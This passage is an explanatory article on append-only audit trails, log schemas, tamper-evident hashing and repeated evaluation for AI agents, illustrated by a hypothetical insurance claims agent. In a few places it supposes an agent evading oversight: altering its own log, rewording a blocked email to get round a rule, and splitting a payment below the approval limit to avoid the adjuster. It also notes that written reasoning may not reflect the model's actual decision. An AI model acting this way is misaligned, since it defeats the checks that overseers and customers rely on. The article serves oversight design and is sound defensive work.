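# Append-only audit trails and repeated evaluation for AI systems in operation

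## What are audit trails and repeated evaluation, and what do they control?

An audit trail is a chronological record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not there can later establish what happened. Repeated evaluation is testing that continues for as long as a system runs, whereas ordinary testing ends when the system goes into service. Organisations use both to control AI systems in operation, meaning systems whose decisions take effect, such as by making a payment, changing a database or sending an email to a customer.

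Audit trails and repeated evaluation are both older than AI. Bookkeepers correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and leaving the mistake legible, and factories sample from a production line for as long as it runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) credits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with the computer security principle that a system unable to prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

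### An agent that pays insurance claims

An agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, email or payment services. Its model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to run a particular tool with particular inputs, for example to pay €640 into a given account. The harness is the software that carries out these requests, returns the results to the model and usually records the run. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the harness, so Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the two combined.

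A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 claims a month. The agent reads each claim and the policy, checks the documents and reaches a decision. It pays claims of up to €1,000 itself and sends larger ones to a human adjuster for the final decision. Before launch, the insurer tested the agent on 500 past claims with known correct outcomes. The agent got 5 wrong, an error rate of 1%, and management approved it. At that rate, the agent would get about 100 claims a month wrong, though the adjuster might catch some of the errors in the larger claims. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The company that developed the agent is the provider, and it can replace the model inside the agent without any action by the insurer.

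If a person spent ten minutes checking each of the insurer's ten thousand monthly claim decisions before it took effect, the checking would take almost 1,700 hours a month, the full-time work of about ten people, and the insurer would have little reason to run the agent. So most decisions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an AI system's failures change in kind at this point. A reader can disregard a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent that deletes files, sends messages and issues payments has already changed something by the time a person reads about it. Single steps can also look harmless, and Tallam points to sequences of permitted actions that add up to something nobody authorised. For example, the insurer's agent might have permission to update a customer's bank details and to pay a claim, and doing one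 after the other can send money to a stranger.

The approval was based on how the agent, as it was then, handled 500 old claims. A few months later, a customer might dispute a payment and ask how the agent arrived at the sum. The insurer can use an audit trail to find out what happened in that case and settle the dispute. The provider might also update the model without telling anyone, or customers might start to send in claims of a kind that was rare among the 500, such as those for damaged e-bike batteries. Repeated evaluation is used to check whether the 1% still holds after such changes.

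### From debugging log to audit trail

Like nearly all software, an agent's harness writes logs. The insurer's are probably debugging logs, though it may believe they are an audit trail. Tallam describes a debugging log as a tool for developers in the middle of an incident: loosely structured text, written wherever a programmer thought to add a line, with no guarantee that it is complete, consistent or unaltered. An audit record is for an auditor, regulator or investigator who arrives long afterwards, perhaps with access to only part of the material, and asks what the system did and under whose authority. Every decision therefore needs a record, and every record needs the same fields. A log line recording that a payment went through is enough for a programmer checking whether the payment service was working. It doesn't help a customer who disputes the sum, or an auditor who asks which version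 of the model was running and whether the limit was €1,000 that day.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise defines an audit trail as a chronological record that allows a sequence of activities to be reconstructed from beginning to end. For AI systems, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds approvals, waivers and the reasons for them to the same record as the technical events. The paper describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators want to know which model version was live, which instructions it ran under and who had approved them, and they find the answers scattered over configuration files, developers' tracking tools and email threads. A proper audit trail would save them that search. However, Ojewale and colleagues concede that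 a trail establishes the order of events but not what caused what, so the bank would still have to interview its staff.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run. It says developers should build the recording into the agent, and deployers should configure it for their own setting, protect the logs and set up alerts.

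An audit trail's first protection is that it is append-only, meaning that people and programs can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes an agent design with such a record and calls it a ledger, a term from bookkeeping. When the adjuster discovers a wrong payment, the correction goes in as a new entry that refers to the old one, so a later reader can see both the error and the correction.

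Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), although operating systems have long offered ways to make a file append-only. An agent with such a log may be able to alter the record of its own actions. Append-only storage is itself a fairly modest safeguard. Nian and colleagues rank it second from the bottom on a four-level scale, above no protection and below records that use hash chains or digital signatures. Whoever administers the storage may be able to lift the append-only restriction. A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it with a short fingerprint, which makes the record tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected but not prevented.

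### Tests before release, tests in use, and monitoring

In an evaluation, a tester gives the system a task, and a program, another model or a person scores the result against criteria fixed in advance. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Anthropic recommends running each task several times. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the tester should check the booking database for a reservation. Likewise, a message that the insurer's claim is paid is weak evidence until someone checks the account in the test copy of the payment system.

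The insurer's run on 500 past claims was a pre-release evaluation that informed only the decision whether to launch. Repeated evaluation applies the same method to the agent in service, using the old test cases, new ones, or both. Anthropic describes moving tasks that an agent has learned to handle into a regression suite after launch. This is a fixed set of tasks that the agent should pass almost every time, and the team keeps running it so that a falling score signals that something has broken. Repeated evaluation is meant to catch drift, a change over time in the inputs, users, environment or system that makes earlier results less informative.

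Live monitoring differs from repeated evaluation, although writers do not agree on where to draw the line. Anthropic lists production monitoring as a separate source of evidence from evaluations, while Ojewale and colleagues count refreshed evaluations as part of operational monitoring, together with other recurring checks and warning signs. The two are worth separating because they differ in whether anyone knows the right answer. A tester knows it for every case in the test but learns nothing about other cases. Monitoring covers every real claim as it comes in, but for most of them nobody yet knows what the correct decision would have been. It can show that the agent paid out a fifth more this week than last, but somebody has to investigate whether the agent is making more mistakes or a storm has passed through the region.

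If the provider silently updates the model and the new version handles familiar claims worse, rerunning the 500 old cases has a fair chance of revealing it. If customers begin to claim for e-bike batteries, the rerun's results will barely change, because the old cases include hardly any such claims. Monitoring may pick up the unfamiliar claims, and the insurer can then write test cases for them, so repeating an evaluation also involves updating its test cases.

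### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Auditors usually divide controls into three types. *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, 2026) defines preventive controls as those that make a problem less likely to occur, detective controls as those that identify it after it has occurred, and corrective controls as those that repair it and deal with its cause. In its example of an agency buying goods, the supervisor's approval before the purchase is preventive, the comparison of order, invoice and delivery records is detective, and whatever staff do about a discrepancy is corrective. A control's type depends on the event in question. Staff compare the records before the agency pays, so the same check that detects a faulty delivery can also prevent a wrong payment.

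An audit trail is a detective control, meaning that it helps people find problems after they occur but does not prevent them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal to have several AI models vet an agent's actions in advance, gives the example of deleted backups, where the data are gone by the time an alert reaches an operator. Designers can combine recording with blocking and add little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a mechanism that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record of it. Such a design still relies on the check to stop an action, because recording alone would let it through.

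Repeated evaluation is also mostly a detective control. When the insurer reruns its test in June and finds an error rate of 3%, the agent has already been deciding real claims at roughly that rate for some time. The exception is a change that the insurer knows about beforehand. If the provider announces an update and the insurer tests the new version before using it on claims, a bad result can keep that version out of service. Somebody still has to act on the result, and if the provider updates the agent without notice, the insurer can't test the new version first.

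In the example, the €1,000 limit prevents bad payments because no money above it moves until the adjuster has decided. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, wants organisations to begin with preventive controls like this one, and its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) puts new emphasis on prevention. One objection is that human approval does not scale. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes it as a bottleneck and adds that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. If the insurer lowered the limit to €50, more payments would need approval, but the adjuster might tire and review them less carefully. When a preventive control would be better but management cannot put one in place, GAO advises stronger and faster detection. GAO calls such cases rare, but they may be fairly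 common with agents that act at high volume.

Detective controls can also deter misconduct. GAO observes that a higher chance of detection and prosecution discourages fraud, and an audit trail may well deter a dishonest claimant or employee who knows about it. Relying on it to deter the agent too would be unwise.

GAO (2026), in its manual for auditing information systems, defines control risk as the likelihood that a significant problem will not be "prevented, or detected and corrected, on a timely basis". Under this definition, detecting a problem is not enough if nobody corrects it. For the insurer, correction might mean recovering a payment, compensating a customer, going back to the previous model version or sending all battery claims to the adjuster. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% adds 200 wrong decisions a month until it is corrected. More frequent testing would shorten that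 period. The audit trail would not, but it would let the insurer find and reopen the claims that the faulty version had decided.

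## What must be recorded about the AI's decisions and about human interventions?

The insurer can identify and reopen the claims that a faulty version of the agent decided only if every entry has included the version since the first claim. Answering most questions that a customer or an auditor might ask later also depends on having recorded the right information from the start, so the choice of fields, known as the schema, determines much of what the insurer can learn from the trail.

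### Eight fields for one disputed claim

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a schema of eight fields for each action by an agent. An action can be a tool call, a decision on an approval request, a handover to another agent or any other step with an outside effect.

Suppose a thief takes a customer's three-year-old e-bike, which cost €2,000 new. The agent proposes to pay €1,280, the bike's current market value. Because that is more than €1,000, the claim goes to the adjuster, who approves it. The customer receives the money and complains that the contract promises the price of a new bike. The table shows the insurer's entry for the payment. "Policy" in the second field means the operator's rules for the agent, not the insurance contract.

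| Field | What it holds | Entry for the e-bike payment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed, with its arguments | Pay €1,280 into the customer's account |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the call, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the rules | €1,000 limit, rules version 14: escalate |
| Human approval | Whether a person authorised the action, who and when, and the prompt that person saw | Adjuster 7 approved at 10:42 on 3 March, after seeing a four-line summary |
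| Execution | The exact command that went to the tool | Transfer of €1,280 at 10:43, with account number and reference |
| Effects | The result, the change it made, or the error | The bank's confirmation; claim status now "paid" instead of "open" |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent retrieved, with a hash of each; the earlier tool results it used; whether it ran in testing or in production | Contract terms, 2023 edition; valuation of €1,280; production |
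| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, its tools and any add-on packages | Hashes that match agent version 5.2 and payment tool 3.0 |
| Delegation provenance | If another agent requested the action: its identity, the matching entry in its log and the authority it passed on | Empty, because no other agent requested the payment |

The context field settles this dispute. The customer's contract falls under the 2025 terms, which pay the price of a new bike for a stolen one, but the agent retrieved the 2023 terms, which pay market value. A log of the payment alone would not reveal the error, since the right person received the sum the adjuster had approved. An investigator can use the hash to check that the archived file is the one the agent read. The old text can't be recovered from the hash, so the insurer also has to keep superseded editions.

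Intent, execution and effects match when everything goes to plan, but they differ if the adjuster changes the sum, a fault in the harness sends the wrong amount, or the bank rejects the transfer. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the effects field to contain the observable result, such as the bank's reply, and not the agent's description of it.

The delegation field is empty here but may be filled in other entries. If the €1,280 figure came from an outside valuation firm's agent, that firm's log would record the insurer's agent as the requester and include the hash of the insurer's entry. An investigator could then follow the request from one company's log to the other's.

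The code provenance list covers the agent's program, tools and packages but not the model. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model while all the hashes in the list stay the same. A company like the insurer should therefore also store any model identifier returned with each response, though this reveals a replacement only if the provider changes the identifier whenever it changes the model.

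Separate fields also make a trail easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent runs, then looked for the evidence by text search in plain logs and by field. When they asked which rule had checked a destructive command, only one of the 79 text matches was right. When they asked whether another agent had delegated the command, one of 13 was right. The search by field returned only correct entries both times. But they chose the failures and questions themselves, and compared their schema with plain logs rather than with a mature audit product, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other systems.

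The structured entries took 476 bytes each, compared with 272 for the plain ones. If each claim produces 20 structured entries, the insurer's 10,000 claims a month need about 95 megabytes, excluding documents, so saving storage is a poor reason to leave a field out.

### Human interventions as events of their own

The e-bike entry records the adjuster's decision as one field of the agent's action. A manager who raises the payment limit, or an operator who halts the agent at night, isn't responding to any one action, so each of these interventions needs its own entry. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives approvals and refusals separate entries too, and links them to the agent's run by a shared identifier. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

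A human intervention is any act in which a person approves, refuses, changes, stops or reverses what the system does, or changes its settings. For each one, the insurer should record who intervened, when and why, which exact action they intervened on, and what they saw.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, recommends identifying the person by a pseudonym or a role instead of a name. If six adjusters share a role, only a pseudonym shows which of them approved the payment. The exact action is the payment of €1,280 into a particular account, and ideally a digital signature ties the approval to those details. The record should also include a copy of what the adjuster saw. In the e-bike case, this was a four-line summary that gave the bike's age and market value but not the edition of the terms, so the adjuster could not have noticed the mistake from it. Without that copy,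 the approval would look careless. As for the reason, the trail can establish only what the person wrote at the time, which may be just "ok".

When a person refuses a proposal, the record should also include the proposal and a link to whatever the agent tried next. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a rule, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the second version. An auditor who finds only the second email can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or got round the rule. Similarly, at the insurer, one adjuster might approve a sum that a colleague had refused an hour earlier.

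An edit changes the proposed action before it runs. If the adjuster raises €1,280 to €2,000, for example, the entry needs both figures. An override replaces the agent's decision, as when the adjuster pays a claim the agent rejected. Sharif provides a field for overrides that records the operator, the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

When somebody stops the agent, the entry should list the steps it had already finished. An operator might halt it after it has marked a claim as paid but before it has sent the transfer, leaving the customer waiting for money that the claims system shows as sent. The entry for a reversal should state what the insurer could undo, such as a payment the bank returned, and what it couldn't, such as the email announcing that payment.

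Changes to prompts, permissions and thresholds affect every later claim. For each permission change, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an entry with the old state, the new state, the event that triggered the change and the person responsible. By reading these entries in order, anyone can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. If a manager raised the insurer's limit to €1,500 at noon on 3 March, a reader could tell that the e-bike payment at 10:43 needed the adjuster's approval, but that the same payment at 12:30 would not have. Ojewale and colleagues also log the rest of the configuration, including prompt templates, document retrieval settings and any return to an earlier version.

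Kühlewind and Birkholz also want an entry for any action that should have been referred to a person but was not. Nobody is there to write the entry when this happens, so an auditor or a checking program would probably have to add it afterwards.

Other human decisions concern the system as a whole, and Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of event for them. An approval authorises something, such as a data set, a model version or a wider rollout. The insurer's management would have entered an approval when it accepted the agent on the basis of 500 test claims. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, within a stated period or scope. After a storm, the head of claims might enter a waiver that lets the agent pay up to €2,000 in one region until the end of March. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that an evaluation was complete. A tester might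 attest that the 500 claims covered every product the insurer sells.

The record of each of these events includes who made the decision, the reason or statement, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. The waiver's end date allows an auditor to notice in April that the agent is still paying €2,000. Ojewale and colleagues built a small tool that prompts staff for these details, so a compliance officer can enter them without touching the agent's software.

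Nian and colleagues object that this scheme follows a model through training, release and monitoring but leaves out much of what an agent does within a run, such as retries and handovers. They see their own work as complementing it. The insurer would need both, because the payment entry records which version of the rules applied to the e-bike and the governance entry records who put that version into force.

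### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

To judge whether a schema is good enough, Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to deliver. They write the auditor's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, r whoever was responsible, and σ the protection of the evidence against alteration. Each element depends on one property of the record, and these properties are their five dimensions of auditability:

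- *Action recoverability* (s): the record includes the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry that notes a payment but not its amount falls short.
- *Lifecycle coverage* (c): the record includes what happened around the action, such as retries, approvals and handovers.
- *Policy checkability* (ν): a program can decide from the record whether the action complied with a given rule.
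- *Responsibility attribution* (r): an auditor can trace the chain from the person who made the request, through agents and tools, to the final effect.
- *Evidence integrity* (σ): nobody can alter the record without detection.

They compared earlier work on agent safety and auditing against this list and found none that covered all five. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. Their own mechanism for checking actions in advance only partly covers responsibility, because it logs which component made a call but not the whole chain of requests behind it.

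For policy checkability, they allow three results: a rule may be kept, broken or undecidable (written ⊥). Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which a rule is certain to be undecidable. Let L be the record, π a rule, F<sub>π</sub> the set of fields needed to decide it, and S<sub>π</sub> the non-empty set of steps whose entries could help to decide it. If some field in F<sub>π</sub> is missing from the entries for every step in S<sub>π</sub>, then π(L) = ⊥.

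If an adjuster must approve every payment above €1,000, an auditor checking that rule needs the amount, the limit in force, the approval and the approver's identity. Suppose the log marks the e-bike payment as "approved" at 10:42 but doesn't record who approved it. The approval could have come from an adjuster, a trainee or a test account. If 1,500 of the month's payments exceed the limit and all lack this information, the auditor can't check the rule for any of them. Nor can the auditor check any other rule that depends on the approver's identity, such as a ban on staff approving claims they entered themselves. Logging more data doesn't help unless it identifies the approver.

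Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep. It follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to require a field, and it is useful mainly as a procedure. The insurer can write down its rules, list the fields each one needs and compare the list with the schema before the agent goes live. Afterwards it may be too late, because nobody can reliably fill in the approver for payments the agent has already made.

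An empty field can also be ambiguous. A blank under "approver" could mean that the rules required no approval, that the agent skipped it or that the recorder missed it. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved. The insurer could remove much of the doubt by writing "not required" in the approver field of a €400 payment.

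All this applies only to rules that a program can check, which excludes whether €1,280 was a fair valuation. Nian and colleagues also do not say how complete a record must be on each dimension, and they have not yet audited any one system on all five.

### The dispute over the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they propose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude this text from their schema. Its form varies between providers and model versions, so they consider it too unstable to serve as a record. It also raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

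The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes the opposite position in its guidance on agents. It asks developers to log how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. It argues that long chains of actions are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and that investigators have to understand a decision as well as list its steps.

Omitting the reasoning does little harm in the e-bike case, because the error is visible in the list of sources. It could do more harm if the agent had settled the claim with two payments of €640, each below the limit. The action entries would show two routine payments. The written reasoning might show that the customer had sent two invoices, or contain a plan to avoid the adjuster. A record of actions also omits any plan the agent considered but rejected.

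However, the Singapore guidance itself cites Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its decision. An investigator can therefore use the written reasoning as a lead but should not treat it as proof of why the model made the decision.

As a compromise, Sharif proposes an optional hash of the reasoning in the audit record. If the insurer keeps the reasoning text in a separate store with tighter access, it can later prove the text is unchanged without showing it to everyone who reads the trail. This is probably the insurer's best option where its contract with the provider allows it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include reasoning only where the model exposes it.

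### What the IETF drafts require

The IETF has not adopted a standard for agent audit records. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session towards forming a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The existing drafts are proposals by individuals and expire after six months unless renewed.

Sharif's draft is the most specific, with twelve mandatory fields in its August 2026 version: an identifier for the record, the time, the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, its details, its outcome, a trust level for the agent's identity, the identifier of the previous record, that record's hash, and the phase. The phase is new in this version and indicates whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written after a payment can document it but can't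 prove that any check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft therefore requires an entry before any action that moves money and expects another afterwards.

Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish four types of record: interactions with users, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, which are linked by shared identifiers. The field names are still placeholders. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) focuses on inspection and adds a record for each session and a package of evidence for regulators.

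| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Proposed and executed call, with arguments | Tool name and a hash of the arguments | Target and operation |
| Rule check | Rule, verdict and version | Outcome; reasons for a denial optional | Authority in force and its expiry |
| Human decision | Approver, prompt shown, time | Optional: operator, reason, original action | Separate record of the approval or refusal |
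| Software | Hashes of agent, tools and packages | Agent version; model identifier optional | Optional evidence of what was running |
| Written reasoning | Excluded | Optional hash | Where the model exposes it |

The mandatory fields in Sharif's draft are not enough for the insurer's rule on payments above €1,000. When the agent refers a claim to a person, the record must identify that person, but the field for what they then did is optional. The draft bars raw inputs from the record to protect privacy, so the sum appears only inside a hash. An auditor with only the trail could see that the agent had made a payment, but not whether it exceeded the limit. The insurer would have to make the field for human decisions mandatory and keep the sums in a separate store, linked to the trail by record number.

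## How is a log made append-only, and how does tampering show?

Well-chosen log fields don't protect anyone if they can be changed after a complaint arrives. In the e-bike case, the agent used the 2023 contract terms when it needed the 2025 terms. The employee who loaded the old terms into the agent's database has a motive to change "2023" to "2025" in the log entry, because the mistake would then look like the adjuster's. In a larger dispute, the insurer itself might want to alter the log. Protections differ mainly in which of these parties they stop or expose, and in whom an outsider still has to trust.

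### Permissions and write-once storage

A database administrator can let the harness add rows to the log but not update or delete them. This protects the log from a faulty agent, and from the employee if the employee has no more rights than the harness. It doesn't protect the log from the administrator, who can lift the restriction, change a row and restore the restriction, leaving a log that looks untouched.

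Write-once storage uses a medium that nobody can rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give recordable discs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer to keep intruders from erasing its log. They add that only hardware of this kind can prevent deletion, while cryptography can at most reveal it. The commercial version is an appliance that accepts new data and rejects changes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that the security of such appliances depends on their correct operation. The e-bike customer would have to trust the insurer that the appliance works correctly and that nobody has replaced the whole disk with one containing an altered log.

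### The hash chain

A hash chain gives an outsider something to check. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. Each entry goes into the function together with the hash of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Entry i also stores h<sub>i−1</sub>. The table shows four entries from the e-bike claim, before and after the employee's edit. The hashes are invented and only four characters long, while SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

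| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the claim | 0000 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent retrieves the contract terms, 2023 edition (edited to "2025") | 7c1e | a93b | **1b66** |
| 3 | Adjuster 7 approves €1,280 | a93b | 40d2 | 40d2 |
| 4 | Transfer of €1,280 | 40d2 | e5f8 | e5f8 |

An auditor recomputes every hash, starting with the first entry. Entry 2 now hashes to 1b66, but entry 3 still stores a93b, so something has changed since the harness wrote entry 3. The auditor learns where the break is but not what the old text was. The same check detects an entry missing from the middle, or two entries in the wrong order. The check fails at the end of the log because no later entry stores entry 4's hash, e5f8. The employee could change the sum in entry 4, or delete the entry, and the remaining hashes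 would still match.

The idea of linking records in this way came from work on dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to prove when a document had existed, for example in a patent dispute, without trusting the service that stamped it. A service that only signs a document's hash and the date can sign a false date. In their scheme, each certificate also contains the hash and time from the previous client's request, plus a hash of the earlier links, and the service tells each client who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients already hold. The only fraud Haber and Stornetta concede is an entirely fake chain, too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check to the end.

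### Keys and signatures

The insurer holds its whole chain, whereas Haber and Stornetta's clients each held a piece of theirs. An employee with write access to the whole log can change entry 2, put its new hash, 1b66, into entry 3, compute entry 3's new hash, put that into entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. The formula contains no secret, so every hash in the altered chain will match. At 20 entries per claim, the insurer writes 200,000 entries a month. Rewriting a month's entries would take about ten seconds at the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for a hash chain without further layers.

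A keyed hash, or message authentication code (MAC), blocks this route for anyone without the key, because the result depends on a secret as well as on the data. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, and an intruder who takes over the machine will find it there. Schneier and Kelsey's answer is to change the key after every entry. The machine starts with a key A<sub>0</sub> and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry j, it computes the chain hash Y<sub>j</sub> and then:

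Z<sub>j</sub> = MAC(A<sub>j</sub>, Y<sub>j</sub>)

A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>)

The logging machine stores Z<sub>j</sub> with the entry and erases A<sub>j</sub>. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds the current key can't work out earlier ones. Cryptographers call this property forward security, and Schneier and Kelsey's journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), is the usual reference for it in logging. The trusted machine can derive every key from A<sub>0</sub> and check the whole log. The intruder can still delete old entries but can't forge replacements, or a valid closing entry at an earlier point, so the trusted machine notices the gap when it next collects the log.

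Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries that the machine writes after an intruder has taken control, because the intruder then decides what it writes. If somebody takes over the insurer's logging machine at noon on 4 March, the e-bike entries of 3 March remain good evidence, but entries from that afternoon onwards are not. The insurer may also struggle to establish that the takeover happened at noon. More frequent contact with the trusted machine shortens the period in doubt, and a logging machine that can reliably send out every entry as it writes it does not need the scheme.

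Forward security also assumes that the log's keeper was honest at the start. If the insurer secretly kept A<sub>0</sub>, it could recompute everything it had not yet handed over. Anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one, so the trusted machine could forge entries too.

With a digital signature, a private key makes the signature and a public key can only check it. This is especially useful for recording human decisions. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a record for the moment when a person decides whether a halted agent may resume. The system assembles the evidence, the person adds a decision with reasons, and the person's signature covers both parts. The system can't forge the signature, and the person can't alter the evidence afterwards without invalidating it. In a test that applied nine kinds of attack to 200 signed records, Fernandez's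 verifier rejected all the manipulated records. If Adjuster 7 had signed the e-bike approval together with the four-line summary, neither the adjuster nor the insurer could later substitute a different summary unnoticed. A thief with the adjuster's key could still sign anything. Fernandez treats this as outside the scheme's protection, but the insurer could require two signatures for large sums.

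Signing the log with the insurer's own key achieves less, because the insurer can rewrite its log and sign it again. If entries are signed individually, even an outsider without the key can delete the last few without invalidating the other signatures, and a reader can't tell from those signatures how long the log should be.

The four levels on which Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity are:

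- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change entries undetected.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: a third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system.

Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed gave records any cryptographic protection, so even level 2 would put the insurer ahead of most. However, the scale has no level above signatures, so a log that its keeper can rewrite and re-sign gets the top grade. That is too generous if the keeper is a party to the dispute.

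### Anchors and forks

Protecting a log against its own keeper requires an anchor, which is a hash of the log's current state stored with a party or on a medium that the keeper does not control. Once an hour, for example, the insurer might send its outside auditor the latest hash and the number of entries. If anyone at the insurer later changes the e-bike entry and recomputes the chain, the new hash for that hour will differ from the one the auditor holds. The auditor can use the number of entries to check whether any are missing from the end of the log. The auditor sees none of the claims, because the hash reveals nothing useful about them.

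The company Surety has run a commercial version of Haber and Stornetta's scheme since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) recounts that Surety prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the chain would also have to replace the newspaper copies in libraries. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine and logs its decisions in a hash chain. Kodathala concedes that this log needs an outside copy too, because somebody with full rights could rewrite the entire database and only an external anchor would reveal it.

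An anchor protects the log only once it has been sent outside the organization. If anchors are sent hourly, an employee has up to an hour to change an entry and recompute the few that follow. A dishonest log keeper could also delay sending an anchor until after altering the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider watch for late anchors, which requires a fixed schedule and someone who checks anchors against it.

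A keeper can also maintain two logs at once. Suppose the insurer copies its log at 10:40 on 3 March and continues the two copies differently. One records that the agent retrieved the 2023 terms, and the other that it retrieved the 2025 terms. The insurer shows the first to its software provider when claiming damages for a faulty agent, and the second to the regulator. This is called a fork, or equivocation. Every link in both versions is correct, so neither reader can detect the fork alone. Crosby and Wallach propose that the readers exchange the hashes they have received, or that the keeper publish each hash where everybody sees the same one. Anchoring the log privately with each reader would not help, because the insurer could give each reader the hash that matches the version it shows them.

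### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove a single fact. To convince the e-bike customer that entry 2 is in the anchored log, the insurer would have to supply every later entry up to the anchor, most of them about other people's claims. A Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs, avoids this. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, and the e-bike entries work the same way. The insurer hashes each of them, giving h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub>, then hashes the results in pairs until one is left:

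h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub> ‖ h<sub>4</sub>)

root = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ h<sub>34</sub>)

A change to any entry changes its hash, the pair's hash and the root, so it is enough to anchor the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 2, the insurer sends the entry itself with h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>34</sub>. The customer hashes the entry to get h<sub>2</sub>, combines it with h<sub>1</sub> to get h<sub>12</sub>, combines that with h<sub>34</sub>, and compares the result with the anchored root. The customer reads only entry 2, since the two hashes are meaningless strings. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2<sup>20</sup>) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison of the two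 structures, proving that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain and took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

Ralph Merkle's trees were already well known when Crosby and Wallach published their paper in 2009. What they added was an efficient way to prove that a growing log had kept its past, even if its keeper was dishonest from the first day. This is now known as a consistency proof. Suppose the auditor holds the root for the four e-bike entries and the log then grows to seven. The insurer sends one hash, h<sub>567</sub>, which covers the three new entries. The auditor combines the old root with it:

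new root = H(old root ‖ h<sub>567</sub>)

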